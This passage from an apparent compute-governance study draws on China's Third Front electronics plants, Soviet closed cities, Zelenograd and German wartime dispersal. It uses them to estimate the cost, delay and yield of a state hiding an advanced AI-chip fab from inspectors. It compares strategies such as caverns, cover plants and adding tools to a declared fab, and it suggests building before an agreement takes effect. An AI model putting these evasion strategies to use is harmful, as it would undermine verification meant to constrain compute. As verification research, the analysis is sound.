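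Factory 709 sent more than 400 managers and skilled workers. In the spring of 1970, before they had a workshop, they crushed stone by hand to make casting sand and built their first machine outdoors. The site was badly organised, and a stocktake found 90 tonnes of cement and 34 tonnes of steel missing. When the ministry asked for 200 machines in 1971, the managers discussed offering 100 or 150, because they were short of milling machines and trained staff.

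Factory 4504 began full operation in 1972, more than three years after the ministry's order. It moved to the city of Xiangyang in the early years of China's market reforms and went bankrupt in 2005.

### The electronics base in Guizhou

Base 083, in the southern province of Guizhou, was a much larger project. It had ten factories around the town of Kaili and nine around Duyun, and later acquired two more near Zunyi. Most took three to four years to start production, which Kendall attributes to the mountains and to the upheavals of the Cultural Revolution.

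One of them was Yongguang, or Factory 873, which made semiconductor components near Kaili. A former worker described its site to Kendall as a "mountain valley within a mountain valley". Staff from Beijing spent more than two days on the train, then crossed a mountain range on narrow and sometimes icy roads. The first arrived in 1966. The local construction company could not handle the work, so the government sent soldiers to help. Yongguang was running by 1970.

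The base relied on established factories for its experts. A former worker at Yuguang, one valley away, remembered about 600 employees in the early days. About 200 came from two parent factories in Chengdu, and 300 were local recruits. Most local recruits at the base had only a middle-school education, and many went to cities such as Beijing and Nanjing for training, some for three years.

This arrangement weakened the parent factories. Beijing Tube Factory, one of Yongguang's two parents, had to send about 800 workers and 300 machines to a different factory in the southwest. It also sent semiconductor specialists to Yongguang, and more staff and imported Japanese equipment to Duyun and Yinchuan. Kendall writes that these transfers devastated the Beijing factory's emerging semiconductor production. China therefore lost some output from a working factory years before the new ones produced anything.

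Secrecy did not last long either, by one account. Factories used code numbers, and workers gave their families a post office box instead of an address. But one retiree told Kendall that everyone soon learned where the factories were and what they made, and that a report about the base appeared in Japan while his own factory was still under construction. This is one man's memory, so it is weak evidence.

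The table lists other Third Front electronics plants for which historians or company records give some detail.

| Plant | Location | Product | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fengguang | Duyun, Guizhou | Semiconductor devices | One of the new plants built in remote areas |
| Tianguang | Tianshui, Gansu | Integrated circuits | Converted from making individual semiconductor devices |
| Xinguang | Qingchuan, Sichuan | Electronics | In an isolated valley on an earthquake fault |
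| Yonghong (Factory 749) | Qin'an, Gansu | Integrated circuits | Founded in 1969, moved to Tianshui city in 1994 |

Yonghong did well after it moved. It was the origin of Huatian, which, according to *Huatian Technology*, is now one of mainland China's largest chip packaging and testing companies, with more than 26,000 employees in 2023. Most of the Base 083 factories went bankrupt in the 1990s, and a few moved to the suburbs of Guiyang, the provincial capital. By the early 2010s, only one Third Front factory was still working in Kaili.

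### What the factories produced

China's electronics industry grew from 461 enterprises in 1965 to 2,531 in 1970, according to Wu and Qian's history of Chinese semiconductors, *中国半导体工业技术体系的起步与成长（1949—1978）* (2021). They report that quality was low at the plants in remote mountains, and that many products were defective. These plants were far from their usual suppliers, so they often had to make do with whatever firms were nearby.

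Financial records show that the factories became much slower at turning materials into sales. In 1965 the electronics enterprises under central control took an average of 248 days to recover the money they had tied up in materials and stock. In 1968 they took 712 days. Some of that increase must be due to the Cultural Revolution, which was at its most violent in those years, but the average was still 700 days in 1973, when the worst disorder was over.

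The physicist Wang Shouwu told a meeting chaired by Deng Xiaoping in 1977 that China's more than 600 semiconductor factories together made fewer integrated circuits in a year than a tenth of the monthly output of one Japanese factory with 2,000 workers. Only some of the 600 belonged to the Third Front. Wu and Qian think China lagged mainly because its firms made parts for the military and neglected civilian customers, who would have paid for better chips.

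The first Chinese company to mass-produce integrated circuits was in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai. Dai, a Chinese industry writer, reports that its Factory 742 spent $66 million between 1980 and 1982 on a production line from Japan's Toshiba. The line could process 10,000 small wafers a month and make 26 million chips a year. The factory succeeded in a city, but it also had foreign machines and a proven process, so comparing it with the hidden or dispersed plants does not show how much location mattered.

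Some remote sites did advanced work. The Sichuan Solid-State Circuit Research Institute, founded in 1968, contributed to an early Chinese memory chip and helped a Beijing factory build the country's first ultra-clean workshop. Zhang (2023), in a Chongqing newspaper, credits a local institute, probably the same one under its later name, with China's first large-scale integrated circuit. Specialists in an inland laboratory could make a few difficult chips, as researchers can today, but the factories struggled to make simpler ones consistently.

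### How much did the Third Front cost?

In *The Third Front* (1988), the first full Western study of the subject, Naughton called the programme "immensely costly" and judged that it had certainly done more far-reaching damage to China's economic development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution. His notes mention a bearing factory near Tianshui where the local water was contaminated, so lorries had to bring in drinking water. He also cites Chinese newspaper reports from 1985 of enterprises leaving the mountains.

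Chinese writers in the 1980s disagreed about how bad the Third Front had been. The harshest critics listed it alongside the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that ended in a catastrophic famine. Others admitted the waste but argued that the factories were worth saving. Official opinion has since become much more favorable, and local governments now present old factories as heritage. Kendall found that many former workers had a less positive view of the Third Front than the one presented in museums.

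More recent economic research suggests that places which received Third Front factories industrialised further in later decades than similar places that did not. This does not necessarily contradict Naughton, because a factory can help the county around it even if the same money would have produced far more on the coast. Naughton's comparison is more relevant to a state deciding where to put a secret fab, since the state would care about making chips rather than developing the local area.

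None of these assessments separates the cost of hiding factories from the cost of building them in poor regions during a political crisis. Kendall argues that daily life in the Third Front was much like life in other state workplaces under Mao, but made harder by the terrain. If so, some of the waste would have occurred anywhere in China. There seems to be no separate estimate of the losses in electronics.

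### Soviet closed cities

The Soviet Union hid much of its nuclear and military work in closed cities, where the state controlled who could live or visit. Many had only a code name. Zelenogorsk, a uranium enrichment town in Siberia founded in 1956, was called Krasnoyarsk-45. At nearby Krasnoyarsk-26, engineers built three plutonium reactors inside a mountain, but two of them discharged hot cooling water into the Yenisei river.

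Closed cities were better at keeping out ordinary visitors than at preventing spy photography. In November 1970 the American agency that analysed spy photographs wrote a 13-page illustrated report titled *Melekess Reactor Development Site Atomic Energy Facilities USSR*. The title shows that analysts had worked out what the site was for. The US government kept the report secret until 2003, so a state can be under observation for decades without anyone outside intelligence agencies knowing.

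American analysts had been studying Soviet electronics for even longer. The CIA's 57-page *The Electronics Industry in the USSR* (1955) predates the first Soviet chip by several years. The report was not necessarily accurate, but the Soviet Union could not keep the existence of a whole industry secret. It had a better chance of hiding what each institute was working on and how well its products performed.

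### Zelenograd

Zelenograd, about 37 kilometres northwest of central Moscow, was the Soviet Union's main centre for microelectronics. The government began building the town in 1958, and Nikita Khrushchev ordered a microelectronics centre there on 8 August 1962, according to *The Fab visualizations*. The town got its name, which means "green city", the following January.

Zelenograd was secret in a different way from Krasnoyarsk-45. It appeared on maps, belonged to Moscow, and was near a railway line, but foreigners could not visit freely, guards controlled access to the institutes, and much of the work was for the military. The Los Angeles Times article *Capitalist Spirit Sweeps Russia's Silicon Valley* describes it as a defence industry town until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Zelenograd resembled a cover facility more than a hidden factory, because outsiders could see the town but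 not what its engineers were making.

The Soviet state hid the identities of two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, who helped to plan the centre after spying for the Soviet Union and fleeing the United States. They lived as Iozef Berg and Filipp Staros, and almost none of their colleagues knew who they were. Western researchers publicly identified Staros as Sarant only in the early 1980s, after his death. Steven Usdin's book about the two men includes the chapter *Zelenograd, the Soviet Silicon Valley, 1962–1965*. More recently, the Shenzhen EUV laboratory has also used false names.

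Hiding chip production did not make it easier. From the 1960s, Soviet officials told engineers to copy American chips. The engineers could see a chip's layout under a microscope, but they had to rediscover how hot the furnace was, how pure the gases were and how the factory cleaned its wafers. By the time a copy worked, American companies had usually moved on to a better chip. Soviet computer designers had a similar problem after the government decided to clone Western machines instead of developing its own.

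Secrecy probably slowed the copying. Soviet engineers could not call an American supplier for help with a machine their government had bought illegally, and could rarely visit foreign factories. Rival ministries shared little with each other. But the country also had poor materials, few civilian customers and a planning system that rewarded quantity, and Western export controls limited what it could buy. Public figures on Soviet yields are too scarce to show how much each factor mattered.

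A 1985 US government report estimated that the Soviet Union was four to six years behind in microelectronics, down from ten years or more in the mid-1970s. It attributed much of this progress to Western equipment that Soviet agents had bought or stolen. But buying in secret also left the Soviet Union open to sabotage. In 1981 a KGB officer gave French intelligence a list of the technology that Soviet agents wanted. American officials later claimed to have used the list to supply faulty chips, some of which ended up in Soviet military equipment.

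Zelenograd eventually made chips in large numbers. In the mid-1990s its largest chipmaker, Mikron, told the Los Angeles Times that it made 250 million a year and exported 80 percent of them. Most were simple, but evidently good enough for foreign customers. The Soviet Union achieved this by building institutes, factories and housing together in one town, while China spread many of its factories among separate valleys.

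### Germany disperses its factories, then digs

Germany offers a better test of how quickly a state can hide working factories. In February 1944, heavy Allied bombing of its fighter aircraft plants led the government to order the most important war industries to disperse. By the end of April, it had split 27 aircraft plants among 329 sites, or about 12 for each original plant, according to *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (Gilbert, 1946).

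The new sites were much harder both to bomb and to run. Gilbert found that moving machines and workers was not too difficult, but there were too few experienced supervisors for so many sites. Inspectors could not check parts properly, and the transport network could not reliably connect the sites. Within a few months, factory managers were demanding underground space so they could bring production back together.

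Lost output is hard to see in the figures. German officials had expected the February raids to halve planned fighter production for about two and a half months, but production of single-engine fighters rose by 30 percent in March and had tripled by September. John Kenneth Galbraith, who directed part of the official American study of the bombing, also noted this rise. Many factories had been working only one shift a day, so the government could add shifts. It could also give aircraft priority over other goods. Without dispersal, production might have risen even more, or further bombing might have destroyed it.

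The *Aircraft Division Industry Report* from the same study names plant dispersal as one of the most important effects of the bombing, which did much of its damage by making Germany reorganise its factories. Japan waited even longer to disperse its plants. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that when Japan's aircraft engine makers finally had to do so, the tunnels, roads and power connections were not ready, and engine production declined.

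Germany's best-known underground factory, near Nordhausen, assembled V-2 rockets. The government chose the site in the autumn of 1943 and was producing rockets there within months. It could move this quickly because the state had been digging the tunnels since 1936 as a fuel store, although Gilbert describes them as built for the factory. The state also relied on prisoners from the Dora concentration camp, thousands of whom died.

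The tunnels at Nordhausen had about 93,000 square metres of working space, nearly 12 times the cleanroom area of the example line used earlier. Gilbert thought them reasonably satisfactory, with acceptable temperature and humidity and not too much dust. Salt mines were much worse because their shafts were too narrow to move people and materials easily, ventilation was difficult, and the salt corroded machines. None of the underground sites contained a complete production process, so they all still depended on outside suppliers and power.

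Messerschmitt and some other companies did better by assembling fighters in narrow wooden sheds in forests along the motorways, using straight stretches of road as runways. Allied photographs showed the aircraft taking off, but Gilbert reports that none revealed the factories, and nobody bombed them. The sheds were cheap and pleasant to work in, but they were possible only because the aircraft were small and the work needed little equipment.

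### What carries over to a modern fab

A secret fab would face almost the same staffing problem as the new factories in Guizhou, which needed people from Beijing and Chengdu. It would need people from SMIC or another working chipmaker. If it had 1,000 staff and took a third of them from existing fabs, as Yuguang did from its parents, more than 300 experienced employees would have to leave their jobs without an obvious new employer. Their old fabs might suffer, and former colleagues would wonder where they had gone.

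Satellites make remote sites less attractive than they were in 1964. The American Corona satellites of that period could photograph objects a few metres across and dropped their film back to Earth in capsules. Commercial satellites now show much finer detail, although analysts may still misjudge what a building is for, as they did at Fordow. A large factory with its own road and power line would attract more attention in an empty valley than in an industrial suburb, so a state hiding from inspectors has less reason to build in the mountains than one hiding from bombers.

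Tolerances have changed even more. Factory 742's imported line printed features of 5 micrometres, around 250 times coarser than the finest on an AI chip. Older products were also tiny, so a given number of defects spoiled a smaller share of them. Suppose a process leaves one chip-killing defect per square centimetre. By the yield formula used earlier, more than 99 percent of transistors a quarter of a square millimetre in size would work, but only about one H100-size die in 3,400 would. Third Front factories had serious quality problems even with products that were far less sensitive to defects.

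German aircraft parts could wait in a railway siding for a week, but some half-finished wafers spoil within hours. A fab divided among several sites might therefore lose more production than the German aircraft industry did when it dispersed.

The greatest difference today may be who supplies the machines. Beijing Tube Factory could send most of what a new plant needed from its own workshops, although even Duyun received some Japanese equipment. An advanced fab now depends on foreign suppliers. After the faulty chips of the 1980s, a state that secretly acquired their machines would have to consider whether someone had tampered with them. Tampering with a scanner would be difficult to detect, because the effects of a small, deliberate alignment error could look like ordinary bad yield.

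## How much would concealment cost in money, time and yield?

The historical cases include no separate figure for the cost of hiding a factory, so an estimate for a hidden fab has to start from the cost of one built openly. Most of that money goes on machines, which cost the same wherever they are installed. Concealment would probably hurt the schedule and yield more than the budget.

### What an open fab costs

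According to figures in Semiconductor Digest, the facility for Exyte's example fab costs about $5 billion, or $125,000 per square metre of cleanroom. Everything else, mostly tools, costs about $15 billion, or $7.5 million per tool. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab with 1,200 tools that costs about $10 billion, or $8.3 million per tool with the building included. On the same basis, Exyte's example costs $10 million per tool.

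At Exyte's rates, the example line with 8,000 square metres of cleanroom would cost about $1 billion to build. Equipping it with 300 tools would cost another $2.25 billion, for a total of $3.25 billion. This may be too low, because an immersion scanner costs perhaps $80 million and even a small line would need a whole one.

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) puts the building at 20 to 40 percent of a fab's capital cost, roughly in line with McGuire's estimate. Quartz (2026) reports that air handling, exhaust and ultrapure water systems make up nearly two thirds of the building's cost.

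The building accounts for an even smaller share of costs over the life of a fab. McKinsey Global Institute modelled a 28-nanometre fab in Taiwan that makes 400,000 wafers a year, and estimated that construction accounts for 10 to 15 percent of the average cost of a wafer, compared with about 35 percent for equipment and 25 percent for materials. Doubling the cost of construction would therefore make each wafer only 10 to 15 percent more expensive.

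### What hiding it would add

The caverns at Sargans are the best available guide to the cost of digging. Amberg Engineering puts them at 13 million francs and 50,000 cubic metres, which works out to 260 francs per cubic metre. At that rate, the example line's seven caverns, totalling 227,000 cubic metres, would cost about 59 million francs, or less than $100 million even after inflation. Bad rock or the need for secrecy might raise the cost to $400 million. The Sargans caverns accounted for about a ninth of the 120 million francs that ESPROS Photonics announced for its whole plant. The share would probably be smaller for an advanced fab, because its machines are much more expensive.

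No comparable precedent exists for the cost of ventilating a fab underground. If air, exhaust and water systems make up two thirds of the $1 billion facility and cost 50 percent more inside a mountain, they would add about $330 million. Burial would then add $0.4 to $0.7 billion in total, or 13 to 22 percent.

Splitting the line between two sites might cost about the same. If the split required 15 percent more cleanroom space and 15 percent more tools, including two more scanners, it would add about $600 million. Transport would cost almost nothing, because the baseline of 300 wafers a month fills only 12 boxes. Two complete lines would cost nearly twice as much as one.

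A cover plant could save money if the state already owned one. The existing shell might be worth $330 million, a tenth of the total, but the state would still have to install a new cleanroom with separate air and water. If it had to buy the plant, at about the $530 million that TSMC paid for a display factory, it would spend more than it saved.

Adding tools to a declared mature-node fab is by far the cheapest option, because the fab already has the scanners, the utilities and most of the staff. The 40 to 75 extra machines estimated earlier would cost $300 to $560 million.

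Two other expenses could exceed the cost of the digging. If the state had to buy half of the 300 tools abroad through intermediaries who doubled the price, it would pay an extra $1.1 billion. Paying 1,000 employees an extra $100,000 a year each to work in secret would add $500 million over five years. Two hundred guards would cost much less, perhaps $10 million a year.

Governments can afford sums like these. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than twice the cost of the whole example line.

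### How long construction takes

VerWey studied about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 and found an average of 682 days between the start of construction and the start of production. The table gives his regional averages in months, alongside more recent estimates. McKinsey Global Institute leaves out design and permits, while Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz includes them in his figures for Europe and the United States.

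| Place | VerWey, 1990–2020 | VerWey, 2010–2020 | McKinsey Global Institute | Blaschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 | not given | not given | not given |
| South Korea | 20 | not given | not given | not given |
| Taiwan | 22 | 21 | 12–16 | about 20, for one very large fab |
| China | 23 | 22 | 12–16 | not given |
| Europe | 23, with the Middle East | not given | about 24 | 34 |
| United States | 24, for all the Americas | 30 | about 24 | 38 |

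A secret project could skip the public permits, but it would lose the more important advantage of an experienced crew. Blaschitz attributed Taiwan's speed to experience, and said that drawings there leave out half the detail a Western builder needs, because the crews "do it every day". A crew that builds one fab inside a mountain would lack that practice, and the state could not easily borrow a commercial crew without revealing the project.

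Removing the rock would take two years, as estimated earlier. Some of the fitting out could begin while crews were still digging, so burial might add one and a half to two years to the 22 months VerWey gives for recent Chinese fabs. The first wafers would then start after about three and a half years.

According to 3DTested, JP Morgan's analysts think SMIC needs about six months to process a wafer for Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI processor, and two more months for packaging and assembly. If a hidden line were equally slow, it would finish its first processor about eight months after starting its first wafer.

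Working in an existing fab can be much quicker. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, began developing a 7-nanometre process at one of its Shanghai fabs in 2025, according to a Reuters report that the Russian news site CNews summarised in March 2026. Three sources said Huawei was helping. Hua Hong aimed to start with a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, no more than two years after the work began. In August, James still described SMIC as the only Chinese company mass-producing 7-nanometre-class logic, so Hua Hong had yet to prove it could meet that target.

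Hua Hong, which was under no treaty and had no inspectors on site, kept a 7-nanometre project in a known fab out of the news for some months until Reuters reported it. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* calls it plausible that Hua Hong adopted SMIC's process, which would explain some of the speed. Reuters could not find out the yield.

### How engineers raise yield

A new process usually ruins most of its chips. Engineers find out which defects are responsible, change a step, and check whether the next wafers are better. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that yields improve because of this deliberate work, and not simply because a fab has processed more wafers. A small hidden line could therefore still improve its yields if it had excellent engineers. But the paper also found that some of what engineers learn applies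 only to the place where they developed the process, so a state that copied a working process into a cavern would have to learn part of it again.

The number of wafers still limits how many changes engineers can test, because yield varies from wafer to wafer even when nobody changes anything. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, calls this variation process noise and explains that it can obscure the results of experiments. By ordinary statistical standards, an experiment that compares an old recipe with a new one needs roughly this many wafers:

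wafers in each group = 16 × (s ÷ g)²

Here s is the standard deviation of yield between wafers and g is the gain that engineers hope to detect. If s is 10 percentage points and g is 5, they need 64 wafers in each group, or 128 in total. The baseline production line could run two such experiments a month if it made nothing else. If s is 20 points, they need 512 wafers in total, which is more than the line starts in seven weeks.

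A hidden line would probably have more process variation than an open one, because its tools would come from different sources and some would be second-hand. Without enough spares, engineers would run worn parts for longer and avoid experiments that might damage a scanner.

They would also have to manage without the toolmakers' engineers, who have often seen the same fault at other fabs. Patel and colleagues claim that if the United States cut off tools and servicing completely, China's existing advanced fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". They were arguing for stricter controls, and a fab that had spent years stockpiling parts should last longer. Improving a tool's performance would still be harder than keeping it running.

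Splitting the staff into separate teams for secrecy would slow them further, because tracing a fault within one site would become as hard as tracing one across two sites.

A state with legal fabs could do some of the learning there. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese fabs often place a domestic tool beside a Western one and calibrate it by running the same experiments on both. Engineers could do this openly for a mature process and then send the improved recipe, or the tool, to the hidden site.

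### The baseline with more defects

The baseline assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process did slightly better, reaching 0.09 only three quarters after volume production began, according to AnandTech's *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*. The article describes anything below 0.5 as usually good, but 0.5 would be far too high for a die as large as the H100's.

The table uses the earlier yield formula to show, for three defect densities, the share of dies that work and the number of wafers needed each month to match 100,000 H100s in a year. The last two columns assume that the state joins two half-size or four quarter-size dies into one processor and loses none in assembly.

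| Defects per cm² | Full-size die, 814 mm² | Half-size dies | Quarter-size dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 percent, 300 wafers | 67 percent, 180 wafers | 82 percent, 140 wafers |
| 0.3 | 9 percent, 1,500 wafers | 29 percent, 400 wafers | 54 percent, 200 wafers |
| 0.5 | 2 percent, 7,700 wafers | 13 percent, 910 wafers | 36 percent, 310 wafers |

If the state had five times the baseline number of defects, it would need 26 times as many wafers to make full-size dies. Switching to quarter-size dies would keep the number of wafers about the same. Spare circuits help in a similar way. If half the area of a full-size die could tolerate defects, the state would need about 450 wafers a month at a defect density of 0.3 and 1,000 at 0.5.

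Smaller dies need links between them, which take up silicon and power. The state would also need a good packaging line and a reliable way to test each die before joining it to the others. All of these figures are for a 5-nanometre-class process. At 7 nanometres, the state would need 1.6 to 3.2 times as many wafers.

A fab making 7,700 wafers a month would no longer be small. It would need about 300 tools even at the tool-to-wafer ratio assumed for a large commercial plant, and many more if the state had bought tools for variety instead of volume. It would also use about 540 litres of immersion resist a month, or 13 percent of SMIC's estimated consumption, far more than the 1 percent that would be easy to divert.

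The hidden line would also be a large part of China's whole industry. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts the country's advanced output at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. That is less than half of SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 for SMIC alone. The two may cover different processes, or one may measure output and the other capacity. The hidden line would equal at least 17 percent of the higher figure and 39 percent of the lower one.

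### What SMIC's yields suggest

SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV for several years, so its results are the best evidence of what a hidden line could achieve. The company does not publish its yields, and the reported figures conflict.

Reuters reported a yield of 20 percent for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50 percent for the older 910B, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). Three months later the Financial Times reported nearly 40 percent for the 910C. The yield had been 20 percent a year before, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), and Huawei wanted to reach 60 percent (Tsai and Li, *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*). Morgan Stanley later expected a yield of only 30 percent for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025, on about 7,000 wafers a month (Wccftech's *Morgan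 Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*).

Some of the conflict may come from what each source counted. A 910C consists of two 910B dies. If each die has a 50 percent chance of working and Huawei joined them without testing them first, both would work in 25 percent of chips, which is close to the 20 percent that Reuters reported. Companies normally test dies first, so this is only a possible explanation. The figures may also include dies made by other companies, since Epoch AI notes that many 910C dies reportedly came from TSMC.

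If the yields are for single dies made by SMIC, the formula can be turned around to give the defect density:

defect density = −ln(yield) ÷ die area

Epoch AI puts the area of a 910C die at about 665 square millimetres. At that size, a yield of 20 percent implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and 40 percent implies 0.14. Those densities would give yields of 14 and 33 percent on H100-size dies, so the baseline would take about 950 or 410 wafers a month, respectively. The real densities could be higher, because Huawei can probably sell some chips with faulty blocks switched off.

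SMIC's experience therefore falls between the first two cases in the table. Engineers on a hidden line would have fewer wafers to learn from and less outside help, so 0.3 would be a respectable result and 0.5 is quite possible in the line's first years.

A secret producer might respond to poor yields by making smaller dies. Huawei's Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies because of yield. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, shrinking the die from 665 to 400 square millimetres would raise the yield from 20 to 38 percent.

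In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a phone processor and found that SMIC's newer N+3 process, which doesn't use EUV, packs in transistors about as densely as TSMC's 6-nanometre process. They inferred that SMIC forms the fins with two rounds of the sidewall method, which is more complex and harder to control than TSMC's version.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 will yield poorly on dies much larger than a phone processor, and calls the process unsuitable for data centres. Epoch AI says the Ascend 950's dies use N+3, yet expects Huawei to make about a million of the chips in 2026. Both can be right if Huawei accepts yields that would bankrupt an ordinary company. A secret production line could accept even lower yields.

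The evidence on yields is weaker for finer processes. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, Lapedus quotes an analyst at the bank TD Cowen who believed that SMIC's "5.5-nanometre" pilot line had yields below 20 percent in 2025. An anonymous claim of 60 to 70 percent circulated, but Wccftech reports that another anonymous source said it was made up.

### The strategies compared

The table compares each strategy with an open fab that costs $3.25 billion and starts production after 22 months. "S" marks an entry taken from a source and "E" an estimate. The yields are for H100-size dies in the first few years, based on an assumed 0.3 to 0.5 defects per square centimetre at a new site.

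| Strategy | Extra cost | Extra time before the first wafer | Yield | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | 13–22 percent (E) | 1.5–2 years (E) | 2–9 percent (E) | Digging, longer ducts, and a new building and process at once |
| Tools added to a declared mature fab | None; $0.3–0.6 billion in all (E) | None; up to 2 years in all, if Hua Hong meets its target (S) | 9–33 percent (E) | Staff must learn a new type of transistor |
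| Cover plant | From 10 percent less to 10 percent more (E) | 0–1 year (E) | 2–9 percent (E) | A separate cleanroom, air supply and set of tools |
| Two sites | About 20 percent (E) | 6–12 months (E) | Under 9 percent (E) | Duplicate tools, and faults that cross from one site to the other |
| Tools bought secretly, on top of any of these | Up to 35 percent (E) | Unknown | Lower | Intermediaries, mixed tools and no servicing |

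The yield estimates are the least reliable part of the table. They don't distinguish between a cavern and a cover plant, because nobody has run an advanced process in either. A state could also raise the hidden site's yield by sending its best engineers there, although its legal fabs would then do worse.

### Can money buy time?

A rich state could afford low yields. If a processed wafer costs $10,000, a working H100-size die costs about $360 at the baseline yield, $1,800 at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, and $9,300 at 0.5, where the yield is about 2 percent. Scher and colleagues use a price of about $31,000 for a finished H100 in 2025, so even the $9,300 die would cost less than a third of what a legal buyer paid for the whole product. The main drawback of a low yield would be having to hide many more wafers.

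Money can also pay for extra lines and parallel experiments, but some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a wafer takes six months to finish, engineers can change an early step and see the effect on finished chips only ten times in five years. Short loops and inspections between steps give faster answers, but they miss faults that appear only in a complete circuit.

SMIC's record gives a rough idea of how quickly a fab can raise its yield. If SMIC's yield on the 910C rose from 20 to 40 percent in a year, its defect density fell by 43 percent. A hidden line that started at 1.0 defects per square centimetre and improved at the same rate would reach 0.5 in about 15 months and 0.3 in a little over two years. At half that rate, it would reach 0.5 in two and a half years and 0.3 in more than four. This is a shaky basis for a forecast, because if Reuters was right about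 the yield in November 2024, SMIC's improvement took only three months.

An underground fab would take about six to eight years to reach a defect density of 0.3, with construction taking three and a half years and learning two to four. A state that accepted quarter-size dies and a defect density of 0.5 could be producing useful numbers of chips after five or six years. Adding tools to a declared fab could take three or four years, or less if engineers brought a working process with them.

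Each extra year also gives other states another chance to find the project. A 5 percent chance of discovery each year becomes 14 percent over three years and 30 percent over seven, by the formula used for several sites. A 20 percent yearly chance becomes 49 percent over three years and 79 percent over seven. Spending more to finish sooner might raise the yearly risk, since a faster project needs more builders and larger orders.

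A state can avoid much of this delay by starting before an agreement takes effect. It could build the fab and train the staff while toolmakers were still free to install and service its machines, and so finish the slowest part of the work before inspectors arrived.
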